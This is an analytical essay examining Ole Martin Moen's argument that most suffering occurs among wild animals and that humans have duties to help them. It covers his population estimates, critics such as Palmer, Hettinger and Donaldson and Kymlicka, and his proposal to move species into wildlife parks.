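# Ole Martin Moen on wild animal suffering and the case for intervention

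## Moen's paper and its claim about how much animals suffer in the wild

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human control. Most of it has natural causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predation. For decades, philosophers concerned with animals wrote mainly about farms and laboratories. In *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, Moen (2016) argues that this leaves out the larger problem. He holds that most of the suffering on Earth almost certainly happens in the wild, that people have duties to help the animals that suffer there, and that those who develop future technologies should keep wild animals in mind.

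Ole Martin Moen is a Norwegian philosopher who works on applied ethics and the theory of value. He received his doctorate from the University of Oslo in 2013 and has been professor of bioethics at Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet) since 2020. His paper on wild animal suffering dates from his years as a postdoctoral fellow in Oslo, but his interest in the subject is older. OsloMet lists a 2010 essay, "Når dyr lider" ("When animals suffer"), in the Norwegian web magazine *Salongen*, and a 2017 public conversation about wild animal suffering.

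Moen's doctoral thesis defended hedonism about value, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. He returned to this view in *An Argument for Hedonism* (2016). A hedonist has reason to value wild nature only for the experiences that creatures have in it or of it. In the animal paper, however, Moen asks readers to grant only that suffering is bad, and he allows that other things may matter too.

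Moen limits his argument in three ways. He writes for people who already care about animal welfare. He discusses only welfare, not other reasons to care about animals. He counts only mammals and birds, because their ability to suffer is the least disputed, and notes that his conclusion is stronger if fish or insects can suffer too.

### The argument in outline

Laid out as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

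1. Suffering is bad, and we have a pro tanto reason to prevent what is bad, meaning a reason that has real weight but that other reasons can outweigh.
2. Most of the world's suffering happens among wild animals.
3. Most of us accept duties of assistance towards other people, that is, duties to prevent or relieve suffering we did not cause, even when the cause is natural. Someone who rejects anthropocentrism (in Moen's use, the view that species membership as such is ethically relevant) cannot then deny all such duties towards animals.
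4. People can already help some wild animals, and future technology may let them help very many.

So the present neglect of wild animals has no good justification, and the subject belongs on the research agenda.

Traditional anthropocentrics care only about human suffering. Many animal advocates reject that view but still care only about suffering that humans cause, an attitude Moen calls the "second anthropocentrism" and argues against. If suffering is bad whatever the species of the sufferer, he finds it unclear why the species of whoever causes it should matter. Whether that is enough to establish a duty to help is a moral question for later. Step 2 is a factual claim, which Moen supports with three others: wild animals far outnumber captive ones, they have the same capacity to suffer, and many of them, perhaps most, suffer at least as much.

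### The headcount

For captive animals, Moen uses a figure of about 25 billion livestock alive at any given time, mostly chickens, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). He leaves out pets and laboratory animals. For wild animals, he relies on Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering in nature, who combined data on how common various animals are in each kind of environment with data on how much of that environment exists worldwide. Tomasik estimated that there are 60 to 200 billion birds and 100 to 1,000 billion mammals.

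The midpoints of those ranges are 130 billion birds and 550 billion mammals. Moen rounds the sum, 680 billion, to 700 billion and describes it as roughly 25 times the captive total. The ratio is closer to 27, or 28 with the rounded figure. Mammals make up four fifths of the sum, and their figure is also the least certain, since the top of its range is ten times the bottom. The arithmetic midpoint of such a wide range tends to be too high. Geometric means, which treat being three times too high and three times too low as equal mistakes, give about 110 billion birds and 316 billion mammals, or 17 times the captive total.

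*Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) puts the number of wild birds at about 50 billion, with a wide margin of error. This newer estimate is a little below Tomasik's lowest figure. Livestock numbers have meanwhile grown, mainly because there are more chickens, and 35 billion is a generous estimate of today's total.

The last column of this table gives a break-even point, which is how much the average wild animal would have to suffer, as a share of what the average captive animal suffers, for total suffering to be equal in the two groups.

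| Assumptions | Wild (billions) | Captive (billions) | Ratio | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moen's midpoints | 680 | 25 | 27 | 4% |
| Tomasik's lowest figures | 160 | 25 | 6.4 | 16% |
| Callaghan and colleagues' birds, Tomasik's lowest mammal figure, more livestock | 150 | 35 | 4.3 | 23% |
| The same birds and livestock, no wild mammals at all | 50 | 35 | 1.4 | 70% |

Wild animals are the larger group in every row, even the absurd one with no mammals, but the case for the word "vastly" is weaker. On Moen's midpoints, a wild animal could suffer a twentieth as much as a battery hen and most of the suffering would still be in the wild. On the more cautious third row, it would have to suffer about a quarter as much, which is a modest requirement but not a trivial one. His claim about suffering "on Earth" also ought to count some eight billion people, whom he leaves out. Including them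 would slightly increase how much each wild animal would have to suffer for the claim to hold.

Moen thinks the ratio would be in the thousands if fish, amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates were included. He calls these animals rare in captivity, which is wrong about fish, since fish farming is a large industry. But wild fish and invertebrates are so numerous that correcting this error would not reverse his result.

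### Whether they suffer as much

Moen bases his case that animals can suffer on their similarity to humans. Sparrows, rabbits and bears have the same kind of neurons, main brain parts and pain pathways as people. They react to injury much as we do, and they stop reacting under anaesthetic. He thinks it would take strong evidence to show that, despite these similarities, only humans are conscious.

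Moen then argues that wild animals can suffer as much as captive ones. If a wild animal and a captive animal both had their skin torn, he sees no compelling reason to think the captive one would hurt more. If there is a difference, he would expect the wild animal to hurt more, since drugs and lack of stimulation make captive animals docile while wild ones stay alert.

That seems right for a wild rabbit and a rabbit in a hutch. But the headcount compares captive animals, mostly chickens, with wild animals, largely small mammals, so Moen also has to assume that a vole's suffering is broadly comparable to a hen's. He gives no argument for this, though the neurology he cites doesn't rule it out. On his midpoints, the wild total would still be larger if a vole felt only a tenth as much as a hen, other things being equal. The same is true on the cautious figures in the third row, though by a smaller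 margin. There, 50 billion birds plus a tenth of 100 billion mammals come to 60 billion, compared with 35 billion captive animals.

It is harder to say how much wild animals suffer. Moen grants that some have long, peaceful lives with plenty of food and few enemies, and that many die quickly. He then compares the rest with farm animals. Farmers keep animals in small cages, castrate them without anaesthetic and brand them with hot irons. But a farm animal typically has enough food and water, a tolerable temperature and no predators to fear. Its death seldom takes minutes or hours, and a farmer will often put down a cow that is seriously ill. Moen offers this as a "provocative" case that a typical wild life may be worse than a typical captive one. He concludes only that it is not clear that the average wild life contains any less suffering than the average captive one.

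His abstract claims, more strikingly, that billions of wild animals probably have lives even more painful than those of captive animals. Five billion would be less than one per cent of 680 billion, so this too commits him to very little about the typical animal. He cites no measurements of injury, disease or stress in wild populations, and nothing here refutes the view that a battery cage is worse than almost anything in a forest. A reader who holds that view can still accept step 2, because there are so many wild animals.

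### Predators, parasites and the very young

Predation is the form of wild suffering that people notice, and others had written about it before Moen. The economist Tyler Cowen in 2003 and the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 2010 both argued that we have at least a pro tanto reason to stop a predator's attack if we could do so easily. Moen thinks predation is a small fraction of the problem. A large animal may take minutes or hours to die after an attack, but death from disease, parasites, drought, flood or cold usually takes longer. Wild animals also have to search constantly for food, and at any moment thousands of them are starving. Nobody is to blame for these deaths, and hardly anyone sees them. Many animals hide their weakness because a predator would take advantage of it.

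This is plausible, but the argument only covers duration. Estimating predation's share would also require knowing how many animals die in each way and how painful each kind of death is. Moen has no figures for either, so "a small fraction" is best read as an informed guess. Predation also matters to the next step of his argument, because predators eat many of the young animals he discusses there.

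Moen holds that very young animals probably bear most of the suffering in nature because of how animals reproduce. Biologists have long distinguished between K-selection, in which parents have few offspring and give each one much care, as humans do, and r-selection, in which they have many and give each one little. The letters come from the standard equation for population growth, in which r stands for the growth rate and K for the number of animals a habitat can support. Most species lie somewhere between the extremes.

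Moen's example is a population in which the average female has 50 offspring every year while the size of the population stays the same. If numbers are stable, each pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to replace it. The rest die early. For a pair that has *n* offspring over its lifetime, the share that dies before adulthood is therefore about

1 − 2/*n*.

If the parents breed for one year, 48 of their 50 offspring die, or 96%. If they breed for three years, 148 of 150 die, or nearly 99%.

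Few mammals or birds breed at anything like that rate. Some small rodents approach it by having one litter after another, but even ten is a large brood for a bird. If a pair has ten young, two survive and eight die, a loss of 80%. If it has ten in each of three seasons, 28 of the 30 die, or 93%. Most of the young die early whenever a pair has more than four in its lifetime. A deer that bears one fawn a year for eight years exceeds that number, though deer are not considered r-selected. So the example is extreme for the animals Moen counts, but his conclusion that most of them die before adulthood does not depend on it.

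Moen's claim depends on animals becoming conscious shortly after birth, a condition he states openly. This presumably excludes eggs that never hatch, which may make up a good part of the losses among birds.

The fact that most animals die young also does not establish that most suffering falls on the young, though Moen may well be right that it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 48 young who die each live for a week, while the two survivors live for two years. The 48 live 336 days in total and the two live 1,460, which is more than four fifths of all the days the family lives. For the young to bear most of the suffering, an average day in their lives has to contain over four times as much of it as an average day in an adult's. That is easy to believe about the day on which a nestling starves, but less obvious for the whole week. If the young typically die within a day or two,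 the required difference is larger still.

### Are most wild lives bad on balance?

The claim that most of the world's suffering is in the wild is easily confused with the claim that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure. The first can be true even if the second is false. If ten captive animals each had five units of suffering and no pleasure, and 270 wild animals each had two units of suffering and six of pleasure, the wild animals would have 540 of the 590 units of suffering, over 90%, but each of them would still have more pleasure than suffering.

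Moen argues for the claim about where suffering occurs. He leans towards the bleaker claim, that the bad outweighs the good in wild animals' lives, when he writes that animals that die in infancy have very little good to offset the bad. But he never asserts this of wild animals in general. Other writers have, though the support for it has weakened in one respect.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995, from a model of how evolution shapes feelings, that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in that model. The corrected model no longer supports Ng's conclusion, but it doesn't show that enjoyment exceeds suffering either. In it, a higher rate of failure to reproduce could make average welfare better or worse depending on the species, because the total depends on how intense the feelings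 are as well as on how many animals have them. For example, if 48 young fail and two succeed, and success feels 24 times as good as failure feels bad, enjoyment and suffering are equal. This example doesn't show that any real animal's joys are that much stronger than its miseries. In Groff and Ng's own illustration, species with more intense experiences leaned towards suffering, and these could well include mammals and birds.

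Luke Hecht (2021), a biologist, proposed a way to make the question measurable. His "welfare expectancy" takes the average welfare of a species at each age, weights it by the share of newborns who live to that age, and adds up the results. It is like life expectancy but includes quality of life, and it guards against treating a life that ends in infancy as if it were a short stretch of adult life. Using it requires data on the welfare of very young animals, such as week-old voles, and Hecht advised researchers to pay more attention to the young.

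In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen, who favours intervention in nature, responds to two critics. He reports that Clare Palmer thinks it hard to determine how well wild animals fare, while Bob Fischer thinks the lives of both r-strategists and K-strategists are typically not worth living, at least if measured by pleasure and pain. Johannsen's position falls between the two. Most sentient animals born are r-strategists, and he thinks the vast majority of them live bad lives because they die early and painfully and spend much of their short time hungry or in danger. But he thinks the few that reach maturity probably have lives worth living, if very hard ones.

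A life can be bad in Johannsen's sense and still be worth living. Johannsen counts a life as not worth living only if, for the foreseeable future, the animal's suffering exceeds its positive experiences. Johannsen does not claim that this is true of r-strategists, or that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. If the good in an r-strategist's life is greater than the bad, though, the margin is small.

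Fischer gives two reasons to doubt the more hopeful verdict on adults. First, he thinks a unit of pain takes more away from a life than a unit of pleasure adds. In *Hedonism Before Bentham*, Moen (2014) uses "negative hedonist" for someone who in some respect prioritizes avoiding pain in this way, and notes that Epicurus is sometimes called one. Second, Fischer borrows David Benatar's observation that tiredness, itches, stress and being too hot or too cold are so common that we stop noticing them, and so we underestimate how much of life is unpleasant. We may underestimate it even more when we judge the lives of animals.

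Johannsen replies that feeling pain is different from being bothered by it. Pain is suffering only if it bothers an animal a good deal, and only suffering weighs more than pleasure. Adults overlook recurring aches because they have learned to live with them, and aches that hardly bother anyone count for little. Grown animals have also learned to find food and avoid danger. Infants have had no time to learn any of this, so the same reasoning makes their short lives look worse.

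The distinction is useful, but there is little evidence for how it applies. Johannsen reasons from how people come to terms with bruises and headaches, and says only that mature wild animals have "presumably" done something similar. Animals may not get used to chronic hunger or a heavy load of parasites. Johannsen is also discussing all sentient animals, including fish and other vertebrates that produce far more offspring than any bird. The judgement that most lives are bad is easier to defend for this wider group than for the mammals and birds in Moen's count.

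Much of what Moen wants does not depend on whether wild animals have good lives overall. A doctor sets a child's broken leg without first asking whether the child's life is good overall, and an animal's suffering can likewise be a reason to help it whatever the rest of its life is like. The question matters much more for proposals that far fewer wild animals should exist. When Moen discusses such a proposal, he considers the objection that billions of the animals affected probably have lives worth living, and he does not dispute it.

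## Whether we owe help to animals that nature harms

Moen holds that there is a pro tanto reason to prevent suffering. If so, anyone who ignores suffering in the wild needs a justification. Moen considers four moral justifications and rejects them all. He separately addresses the practical excuse that nothing can be done.

### Natural suffering and ethical language

The simplest justification for not helping wild animals is that their suffering is natural and therefore not bad. Moen replies that the premise that natural suffering is not bad is almost certainly false, since cancers and infections are natural and we think them very bad. He then compares being hit on the head by a rock that a man throws at you with being hit by one that an avalanche sends down. Either way, you are in severe pain for two days. Only the man could be to blame, but the damage is equally bad, and if you had to suffer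 one of the two, you probably wouldn't care much which.

This answers the claim about badness but not the question of who must act, since Moen allows that responsibility may differ between the two cases. Some defenders of wild nature accept his answer. Hettinger (2018), in *Naturalness, Wild-Animal Suffering, and Palmer on Laissez-Faire*, opposes large interventions to help wild animals but agrees that their pain is bad in itself, even when it usefully warns them of injury.

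Another justification for not helping wild animals is that ethical terms have no place in wild nature. Moen concedes much of this, since animals presumably cannot act justly or unjustly, and duty, desert and honesty arguably mean nothing among them. But a creature can be harmed even if it cannot do wrong. Duty and desert don't apply to what toddlers do to each other before they can speak, either, and we still think a toddler's life can go better or worse and that this matters.

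The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott called it "biologically preposterous" to claim that suffering is bad for those who experience it. Jeff McMahan answered that one might as well call the claim mathematically preposterous, because it isn't about biology. Moen adds that biologists also explain human behaviour without ethical terms, yet most of us still apply those terms to people. McMahan also holds that the badness of suffering is a part of reality that natural science cannot detect. A reader who doubts that there are such moral facts can still accept Moen's narrower point that one discipline need not be limited to the vocabulary of another.

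### "Other nations"

The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan described wild animals as "other nations" that people should leave to "carve out their own destiny". Moen objects to grouping wild animals together in this way, because a tiger attacking a gazelle is as much an outsider to the gazelle as a human would be. He also asks why Regan assumes that gazelles are "radical libertarians" who want only to be left alone. Regan also wrote that wild animals don't need our help in the struggle for survival. Moen thinks this is at best half true of species, most of which have died out through no fault of ours, and false of many individual animals. Only individuals can suffer.

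Moen's argument is stronger than Regan's here, but he is answering only a few sentences of Regan's. He doesn't discuss *Zoopolis* (2011), in which Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka had already developed a similar idea into a political theory. They would give wild animals sovereignty over the places where they live. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), they explain that the animals need not already form a community, because the purpose of sovereignty is protection. Predator and prey on a coral reef have opposed interests, but both need the reef, and sovereignty would protect it from people who want to exploit or pollute it. The conflict between the tiger and the gazelle is therefore not an objection to this version of the idea.

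Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that we should sometimes help wild animals, whether through small acts of compassion, such as distracting a predator that is about to strike, or through aid against a plague that threatens a whole ecosystem. They object to ending predation and hunger altogether, because they think this would mean keeping animals apart and controlling how they move and breed. They draw a comparison with human states. Murder rates in some countries are almost a hundred times those in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer, because people also have an interest in leading their own way of life.

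Donaldson and Kymlicka were replying in part to the philosopher Oscar Horta, who thinks most wild populations are closer to failed states. In *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, Horta (2013) argues that most animals die soon after birth, so limited aid has no better earlier condition to restore. An animal that dies in its first days has no autonomy for us to respect. Horta also points out that Donaldson and Kymlicka don't consider domestic animals' dependence on people bad in itself. If so, it is hard to see why independence should be valuable in itself for wild animals.

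Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that it is wrong to make animals dependent when they can run their own lives, and that rescuing the others on a massive scale would do this. But they concede to Horta that many animals have little chance of a flourishing life in the wild, and that an interest in self-determination is easier to attribute to social animals that have few young. Because sovereignty is meant to protect animals, it justifies keeping bulldozers out of a forest but not vets. Their case against large-scale help must therefore rest on the freedom of the animals that live long enough to use it.

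In the doctoral thesis *The Ethics of Wild Animal Suffering*, Beka Jalagania (2021) argues that wild animals' freedom matters less than their suffering, because an animal's interest in staying alive and out of pain is stronger than its interest in liberty. Jalagania adds that animals without much self-awareness lose less when others manage their lives. This argument is easy to accept for a starving nestling but harder to accept for a grown wild animal in captivity. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite evidence that animals in zoos and circuses keep trying to escape and attacking people, even after long periods under human management.

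### From the drowning child to the drowning puppy

The last justification is that we must not harm wild animals but need not help them. Moen answers with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. You come across a child drowning in a pond and could rescue the child at a modest sacrifice. Most people think you have a duty to do so. The duty seems roughly as strong whether the child slipped or was pushed by someone who now won't help. So we do have duties to prevent suffering that has a natural cause.

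Moen then asks us to imagine a puppy in the pond instead of a child. He allows that we may have weaker reasons to save the puppy, since a child may have better reasoning abilities, a richer emotional life, plans, and a family who would mourn. But if the only downside is having to clean our trousers, he thinks we should save the puppy, even if it fell in by accident.

Rejecting anthropocentrism only rules out refusing to help the puppy just because it is a dog. Someone who accepts a duty to the child but not to the puppy must therefore name another difference between them, one that removes the duty altogether rather than merely weakening it. The differences Moen lists seem only to weaken it, but he hasn't shown that no other difference, such as one of relationship rather than species, could remove it.

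A puppy is also an odd choice for an argument about wild animals, because people who deny that we have duties to wild animals usually accept that we have duties to domestic ones. Clare Palmer built her 2010 book *Animal Ethics in Context* around that contrast. As Jalagania recounts, Palmer compares wildebeest that drowned while crossing Kenya's Mara River with a case of neglect in which 32 horses died. The horses' deaths caused public outrage, but few people blamed the bystanders who let the wildebeest drown.

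A drowning fox cub would have tested Moen's claim better. Many people would probably pull it out, though some would call this kind and not obligatory. Jalagania distinguishes kindness from duty by asking whether we would condemn someone who walked past. When a video showed at least 18 people passing an injured two-year-old girl in China, viewers condemned them, which makes sense only if the passers-by had a duty to help. By that test, the reaction to the wildebeest counts against Moen, but only slightly, because hauling large animals out of a river is difficult and dangerous.

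### Whether duties to help depend on relationships

Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, distinguishes harming an animal, which makes it worse off than it would have been without us, from failing to help it, which leaves it as it would have been. Palmer thinks we have a general duty not to harm sentient creatures, but a duty to help only where some relationship or history creates one. People who breed an animal that cannot look after itself must care for it, much as parents must care for a child. Distant people have a claim on us because social and economic ties connect nearly everyone, benefiting some and making others suffer. Truly wild animals have no such tie to us, so we may free one from a snowdrift but don't have to.

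On Palmer's view, an animal's species does not determine whether we owe it care. A zoo owes care to the wolf it keeps, but nobody owes care to a wolf in the forest. Palmer can also answer Moen's complaint about the "second anthropocentrism", which is caring about animal suffering only when humans cause it. On her view, the cause matters because we are responsible for what we have done, not because of the species of whoever did it.

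If duties to help depend on relationships, as Palmer holds, it is unclear why a passer-by must save a stranger's child from drowning in a pond. In her 2010 book, Palmer suggested that communication, trade and political institutions connect all humans in one community, and that membership creates at least weak duties of rescue. Jalagania objects that nobody has shown why such thin ties should matter so much, and that people often appeal to similar ties to defend favouring humans over animals. Hettinger notes that a thousand years ago, before human societies were so connected, Palmer's view would have let people with plenty leave unrelated strangers to starve. It would also leave us with no duty to help a suffering extraterrestrial today.

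These are strong objections. The child seems to have a claim on anyone who can easily save her simply because she is in danger, and animals can be in danger too. But Jalagania agrees with Palmer that harming is worse than allowing harm. The reply shows that allowing harm can also be wrong, but the duty to help wild animals may still be much weaker than the duty not to hurt them.

Palmer's view may also require more help than it first appears to. Climate change, construction and fires that people start affect many wild animals, and she accepts that such effects may create duties to most sentient animals. These duties would be weaker than a breeder's, and animals that lose nothing from human activity, which could include a rabbit starving in an ordinary winter, would still have no claim to help. Hettinger complains that this largely abandons the policy of leaving nature alone, and it does bring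 Palmer closer to Moen in practice.

### Do nearly all ethical theories agree?

Moen finds it hard to see how any ethical theory could let us ignore wild animals the way we do now, apart from egoism, strict anthropocentrism and the idea that everything natural is good. He claims, more cautiously, that anyone whose theory includes both concern for animal welfare and duties of assistance should care about wild animals, though perhaps less than utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total welfare.

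Neither Palmer's view nor a theory of rights like Regan's fits any of Moen's three exceptions. On a theory like Regan's, we must help an animal when someone violates its rights, but we have no such duty when a tiger or an avalanche kills it, since neither can violate rights. Hettinger reports that Dale Jamieson and others objected that this reasoning also seems to leave a person under an avalanche with no claim to rescue.

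Hettinger's own view avoids that problem. Hettinger values naturalness, the degree to which something is free of human influence, and thinks it matters more as human influence spreads. We would stop admiring the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone if we learned that park staff timed its eruptions with baking soda. Hettinger accepts that wild animals' suffering gives us a reason to help, and that it may often be good to shoot a dying elk. On a large scale, though, Hettinger thinks naturalness typically matters more than relieving suffering. Rescuing people seldom reduces naturalness much, so we still have duties to help them.

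The dispute with Moen is then about how much naturalness matters relative to pain. The geyser is evidence that we care about naturalness, but not that it outweighs the pain of billions of animals. If doctors could end an agonising disease among the people of a remote valley only by transforming the valley's ecology, few of us would refuse for the sake of its naturalness. To refuse when the victims are voles, Hettinger has to count their pain for much less than human pain. Hettinger says that pain among animals within human culture is a much greater reason for concern than pain in the wild, but says little about why.

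### Emergencies and permanent suffering

In a later paper, *The ethics of emergencies*, Sterri and Moen (2020) raise a more awkward challenge. They ask why we feel bound to ruin $3,000 worth of clothes and electronics to save a drowning child, but not to give $3,000 to a charity that could be expected to save a life from malaria. They propose that emergency duties work like informal insurance. Our willingness to rescue others is the premium, and in return we can expect to be rescued ourselves.

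Such a scheme suits dangers that are serious, rare and unexpected, and that people nearby must deal with at once. If we also had to rush to meet every constant and predictable need, we could hardly function as friends, parents or workers, so Sterri and Moen think institutions usually meet those needs better. They warn philosophers not to treat our demanding duties in emergencies as evidence of equally strong duties elsewhere.

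Neither paper applies this model to wild animals, so the comparison is not Moen's. But winter hunger, parasites and the early death of most young are about as constant and predictable as needs can be. A child pulled from a pond usually goes back to normal life, whereas a vole saved from starving today may starve next week. A vole also can't contribute to the insurance, since it will never rescue anyone. A puppy might be covered through an owner who wants others to save it, but a wild animal has no owner.

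How far this excludes animals depends on what justifies the scheme. Sterri and Moen think several moral theories could support it. One possible justification is that reasonable people would agree to it for their own security, which leaves animals out unless people choose to include them. Another is that following the rule has the best results. In that case results for animals count too, and a rule of saving any animal we can easily save might qualify.

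The insurance model doesn't cancel duties to wild animals in either case. Sterri and Moen allow that we may also have strong duties of beneficence, or duties to do good for others, which might require us to give away a substantial part of our income, and wild animals could have a claim of this sort. In his 2016 argument, Moen uses the pond mainly to show that a natural cause doesn't remove a duty, and the model leaves that point intact. The model does weaken the step from one puppy to hundreds of billions of wild animals. Someone who concludes that we must do as much for each of them as for the puppy makes the inference that Moen later warned against.

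In *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue*, the political theorist David Miller treats the duty to rescue fellow human beings as a distinct kind of duty, which arises from a direct physical encounter. If he is right, the pond case is poor evidence about what we owe to animals that nobody ever meets.

A duty of beneficence also leaves more room for choice than a duty of rescue. On the insurance model, you must save the drowning child even if it ruins a watch that you were about to sell to save three children from malaria. A duty of beneficence doesn't give priority to whoever is in front of us. Helping wild animals would compete with buying malaria nets for the same money, and the strength of the animals' claim would depend heavily on how much good anyone could do for them.

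## Whether intervention could work, and the proposal for wildlife parks

In 1973 Peter Singer was fairly sure that interfering with wildlife would increase animals' suffering overall, judging by what had happened when people reshaped nature for their own purposes. He argued that lions have a role in the ecology of their habitat, and that nobody could know the long-term effects of stopping them from killing gazelles.

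Moen thinks Singer is wrong, but he first considers what would follow if Singer were right. He compares us to a poor peasant living next to a concentration camp. The peasant can't close the camp, but he should at least admit that what happens there is terrible, stand ready to help anyone who escapes, and keep asking whether there is really nothing he can do. Most people, including most animal ethicists, do none of this for wild animals. The comparison suggests that being unable to help today is a reason to look for ways to help, though it doesn't prove that help is possible.

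Moen also denies that we can learn much from the historical record, because people have almost never intervened in nature to spare animals harm. He thinks they would probably have done much better if that had been their aim. This is only half convincing, because some past interventions failed even at their own aims. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, recounts how settlers brought rabbits to New Zealand for food and sport, and then stoats to control the rabbits, but the stoats preyed on native birds. Katz argues more convincingly that such episodes are weak evidence because ecology was a young science at the time and nobody knows how they affected animal welfare overall. Katz also makes Moen's point about aims, but credits it to the philosopher Catia Faria and doesn't mention Moen.

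Singer later wrote that we do enough if we stop our own unnecessary killing and cruelty. Moen asks how a utilitarian who wants the best possible total can call any fixed amount of help "enough". He adds that by 2015 Singer seemed to have changed his mind about wild animals, though he had not said so in print.

### Helping one animal at a time

People can already feed wild animals, shelter them, give them basic veterinary care and put down those that are suffering badly. Moen defends such help against the objection that it is naive when so many others go on suffering. He points out that nobody says this about Oskar Schindler, who saved people from the camps while millions died. It meant everything to the people he saved. The number of other victims matters when we decide where to spend limited resources, but it doesn't make saving one animal any less worthwhile.

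Katz sees a different problem. A rescued animal goes back to a place where food is scarce, and what it eats may leave another animal to starve. Katz gives the example of feral cats: if people only feed and treat them, the colony grows until food and care run short again, whereas neutering reduces competition and leaves the cats much better off. Katz allows for a few exceptions, such as small, isolated ecosystems.

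Moen's comparison with Schindler misses the problem of competition, because the people Schindler saved didn't take food from others. This problem is more serious for some kinds of help than for others. Feeding deer through a hard winter may mean that more of them go hungry the next year. Putting down an animal that is dying slowly adds no competitor, and a vet who treats an animal can sometimes sterilize it too.

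### Rewilding

Moen's other immediate proposal is to end rewilding, which means returning land to natural processes, often by reintroducing species that have disappeared from it. The biologist E. O. Wilson wanted to rewild half the Earth, the writer George Monbiot defends rewilding on a smaller scale, and several groups work to bring back wolves, beavers and lynx. Moen says these programmes cause much unnecessary suffering and that stopping them would save money.

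*Understanding rewilding*, an online essay, makes a similar complaint about plans to return lynx to Scotland, objecting that such proposals play down or ignore the suffering of deer and other prey. A consultation on releasing perhaps 20 lynx over several years began there in January 2026 and reached about 89,000 households. The region might eventually support up to 250 lynx.

Moen himself thinks predation is a small part of the problem, and although a lynx hurts the deer it kills, fewer deer may starve if there are fewer of them. Delon and Purves point out in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018) that nobody knows whether Europe had more or less suffering after people eliminated its wolves. They think the return of wolves to Yellowstone arguably benefited animals in several ways, while Katz thinks the overall effect there is impossible to judge. Beavers are an especially odd target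 because they eat plants, and Katz describes them as important to their ecosystems and doing little direct harm to other animals. Moen has no evidence that would justify ending all reintroductions, and his case would be stronger if he instead asked for a welfare assessment before each one.

### The Noah's Ark Suggestion

Moen rejects the idea of bombing the forests with aspirin. This might relieve some pain for a while, but it would disturb the animals and could leave them worse off once the drug stopped working. He also has doubts about Jeff McMahan's and David Pearce's proposals to change wild animals genetically. He thinks the least problematic strategy, which he calls the Noah's Ark Suggestion, would be to drastically reduce the number of sentient animals in the wild and keep members of every species in large wildlife parks, where people could prevent the worst suffering.

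Moen says that his defence of the plan is only partial, and he doesn't argue that anyone should carry it out. He offers it as an example to show that we can't simply assume nothing can be done about wild animal suffering, now or in the future. Doubts about whether the plan would reduce suffering at all therefore weaken the example more than objections that it would be wrong for some other reason. If the plan would reduce suffering, it still shows that large-scale help is conceivable, even if carrying it out would be wrong.

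### Killing animals or preventing births

One objection is that the plan would require killing enormous numbers of animals, billions of which probably have lives worth living. Moen replies that the killing might be worth it, and asks us to imagine a burning barn with 20 cows inside. If we do nothing, 10 will escape unharmed and 10 will burn to death in agony. Our only other option is to kill all 20 instantly with gas. Moen says that if burning to death is a tragedy for a cow but dying painlessly is not, we have a strong reason to kill them all.

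Moen supports the idea that painless death is no tragedy by noting that people seldom think such a death harms an animal much. But he spends most of the paper arguing that common attitudes to animals are wrong. His hedonism also counts against the idea, since a healthy cow that dies today loses all the pleasure it would have had. And in the barn example, we have only two options, while in the wild there may be others.

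Moen suggests that people could first move enough animals into parks and then sterilize the rest, so that wild populations would die out without anyone killing an animal. Some animals that could have had good lives would never exist, but Moen thinks this is a much smaller loss than killing, because never being born presumably harms no one.

Preventing good lives could still be a loss. If pleasure is good in itself, a world without those animals' pleasures lacks something good, even if no one is worse off. Moen's reply also applies to pain. An animal that never exists doesn't miss its pleasures, but it doesn't gain relief from pain either, and sterilization is meant to prevent painful lives. To count the pain it prevents and ignore the pleasure, Moen would need a reason to treat the two differently, and the paper doesn't give one.

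Suppose, for illustration, that sterilization prevents 100 lives. Ninety would each have had 10 more units of suffering than of pleasure, and ten would each have had 50 more units of pleasure than of suffering. Preventing all 100 is a net gain of 400 units. If the surplus of pleasure in each of the ten good lives had been 100 units, it would be a net loss of 100. Whether sterilization is worthwhile therefore depends on whether wild lives are bad on balance, and the evidence does not settle that. Sterilization would still reduce the suffering of mammals and birds, and Moen's example requires only that.

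### Life in the parks

Another objection is that keeping species in parks might endanger them. Moen doubts that species have value apart from the well-being of their members. He also thinks species could be safer in parks than in the wild, especially if keepers used modern reproductive technology and stored frozen eggs, sperm and embryos. He adds that few species die out when people actively protect them.

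Animals in the parks might also be miserable because they could not act on their instincts. Moen answers that if the parks were large, varied and in the animals' natural habitats, most animals could live almost as they do now, but without the most extreme suffering.

It would be hard to achieve both. If animals live almost as they do now, predators will hunt and most parents will have more young than can survive. To prevent this, keepers would have to separate predators from prey, feed the predators something else, and limit births in one species after another, indefinitely. Moen doesn't explain how they would do this, or how much of the animals' present way of life would remain.

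Delon (2022), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, doesn't discuss Moen but helps to explain what the animals might lose. Delon thinks animals are free to the extent they have a suitably large range of options and nothing impedes their control over them. Animals often seem to want control as well as comfort, and will sometimes give up some pleasure to get it. Singer observed that a sow with food and a warm, dry place to lie down may still repeat the same pointless movements because she has nothing to do. Delon concludes that a minimum of freedom is a basic condition of well-being and that we should not take it away.

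On this view, a large park might be acceptable where a set of enclosures would not. Delon doesn't oppose intervention in principle, since hunger and predators also restrict what animals can do. He accepts that large enough benefits could make up for some loss of freedom. Even a hedonist has reason to care about freedom, because it may lead to pleasures that no keeper could plan or replace. Johannsen agrees that freedom to act is probably part of an animal's well-being, but argues that it matters most for animals that can manage the dangers around them, or have a good chance of learning to. The loss of freedom in a park would therefore mainly harm grown animals, which are also the most likely to have had good lives in the wild.

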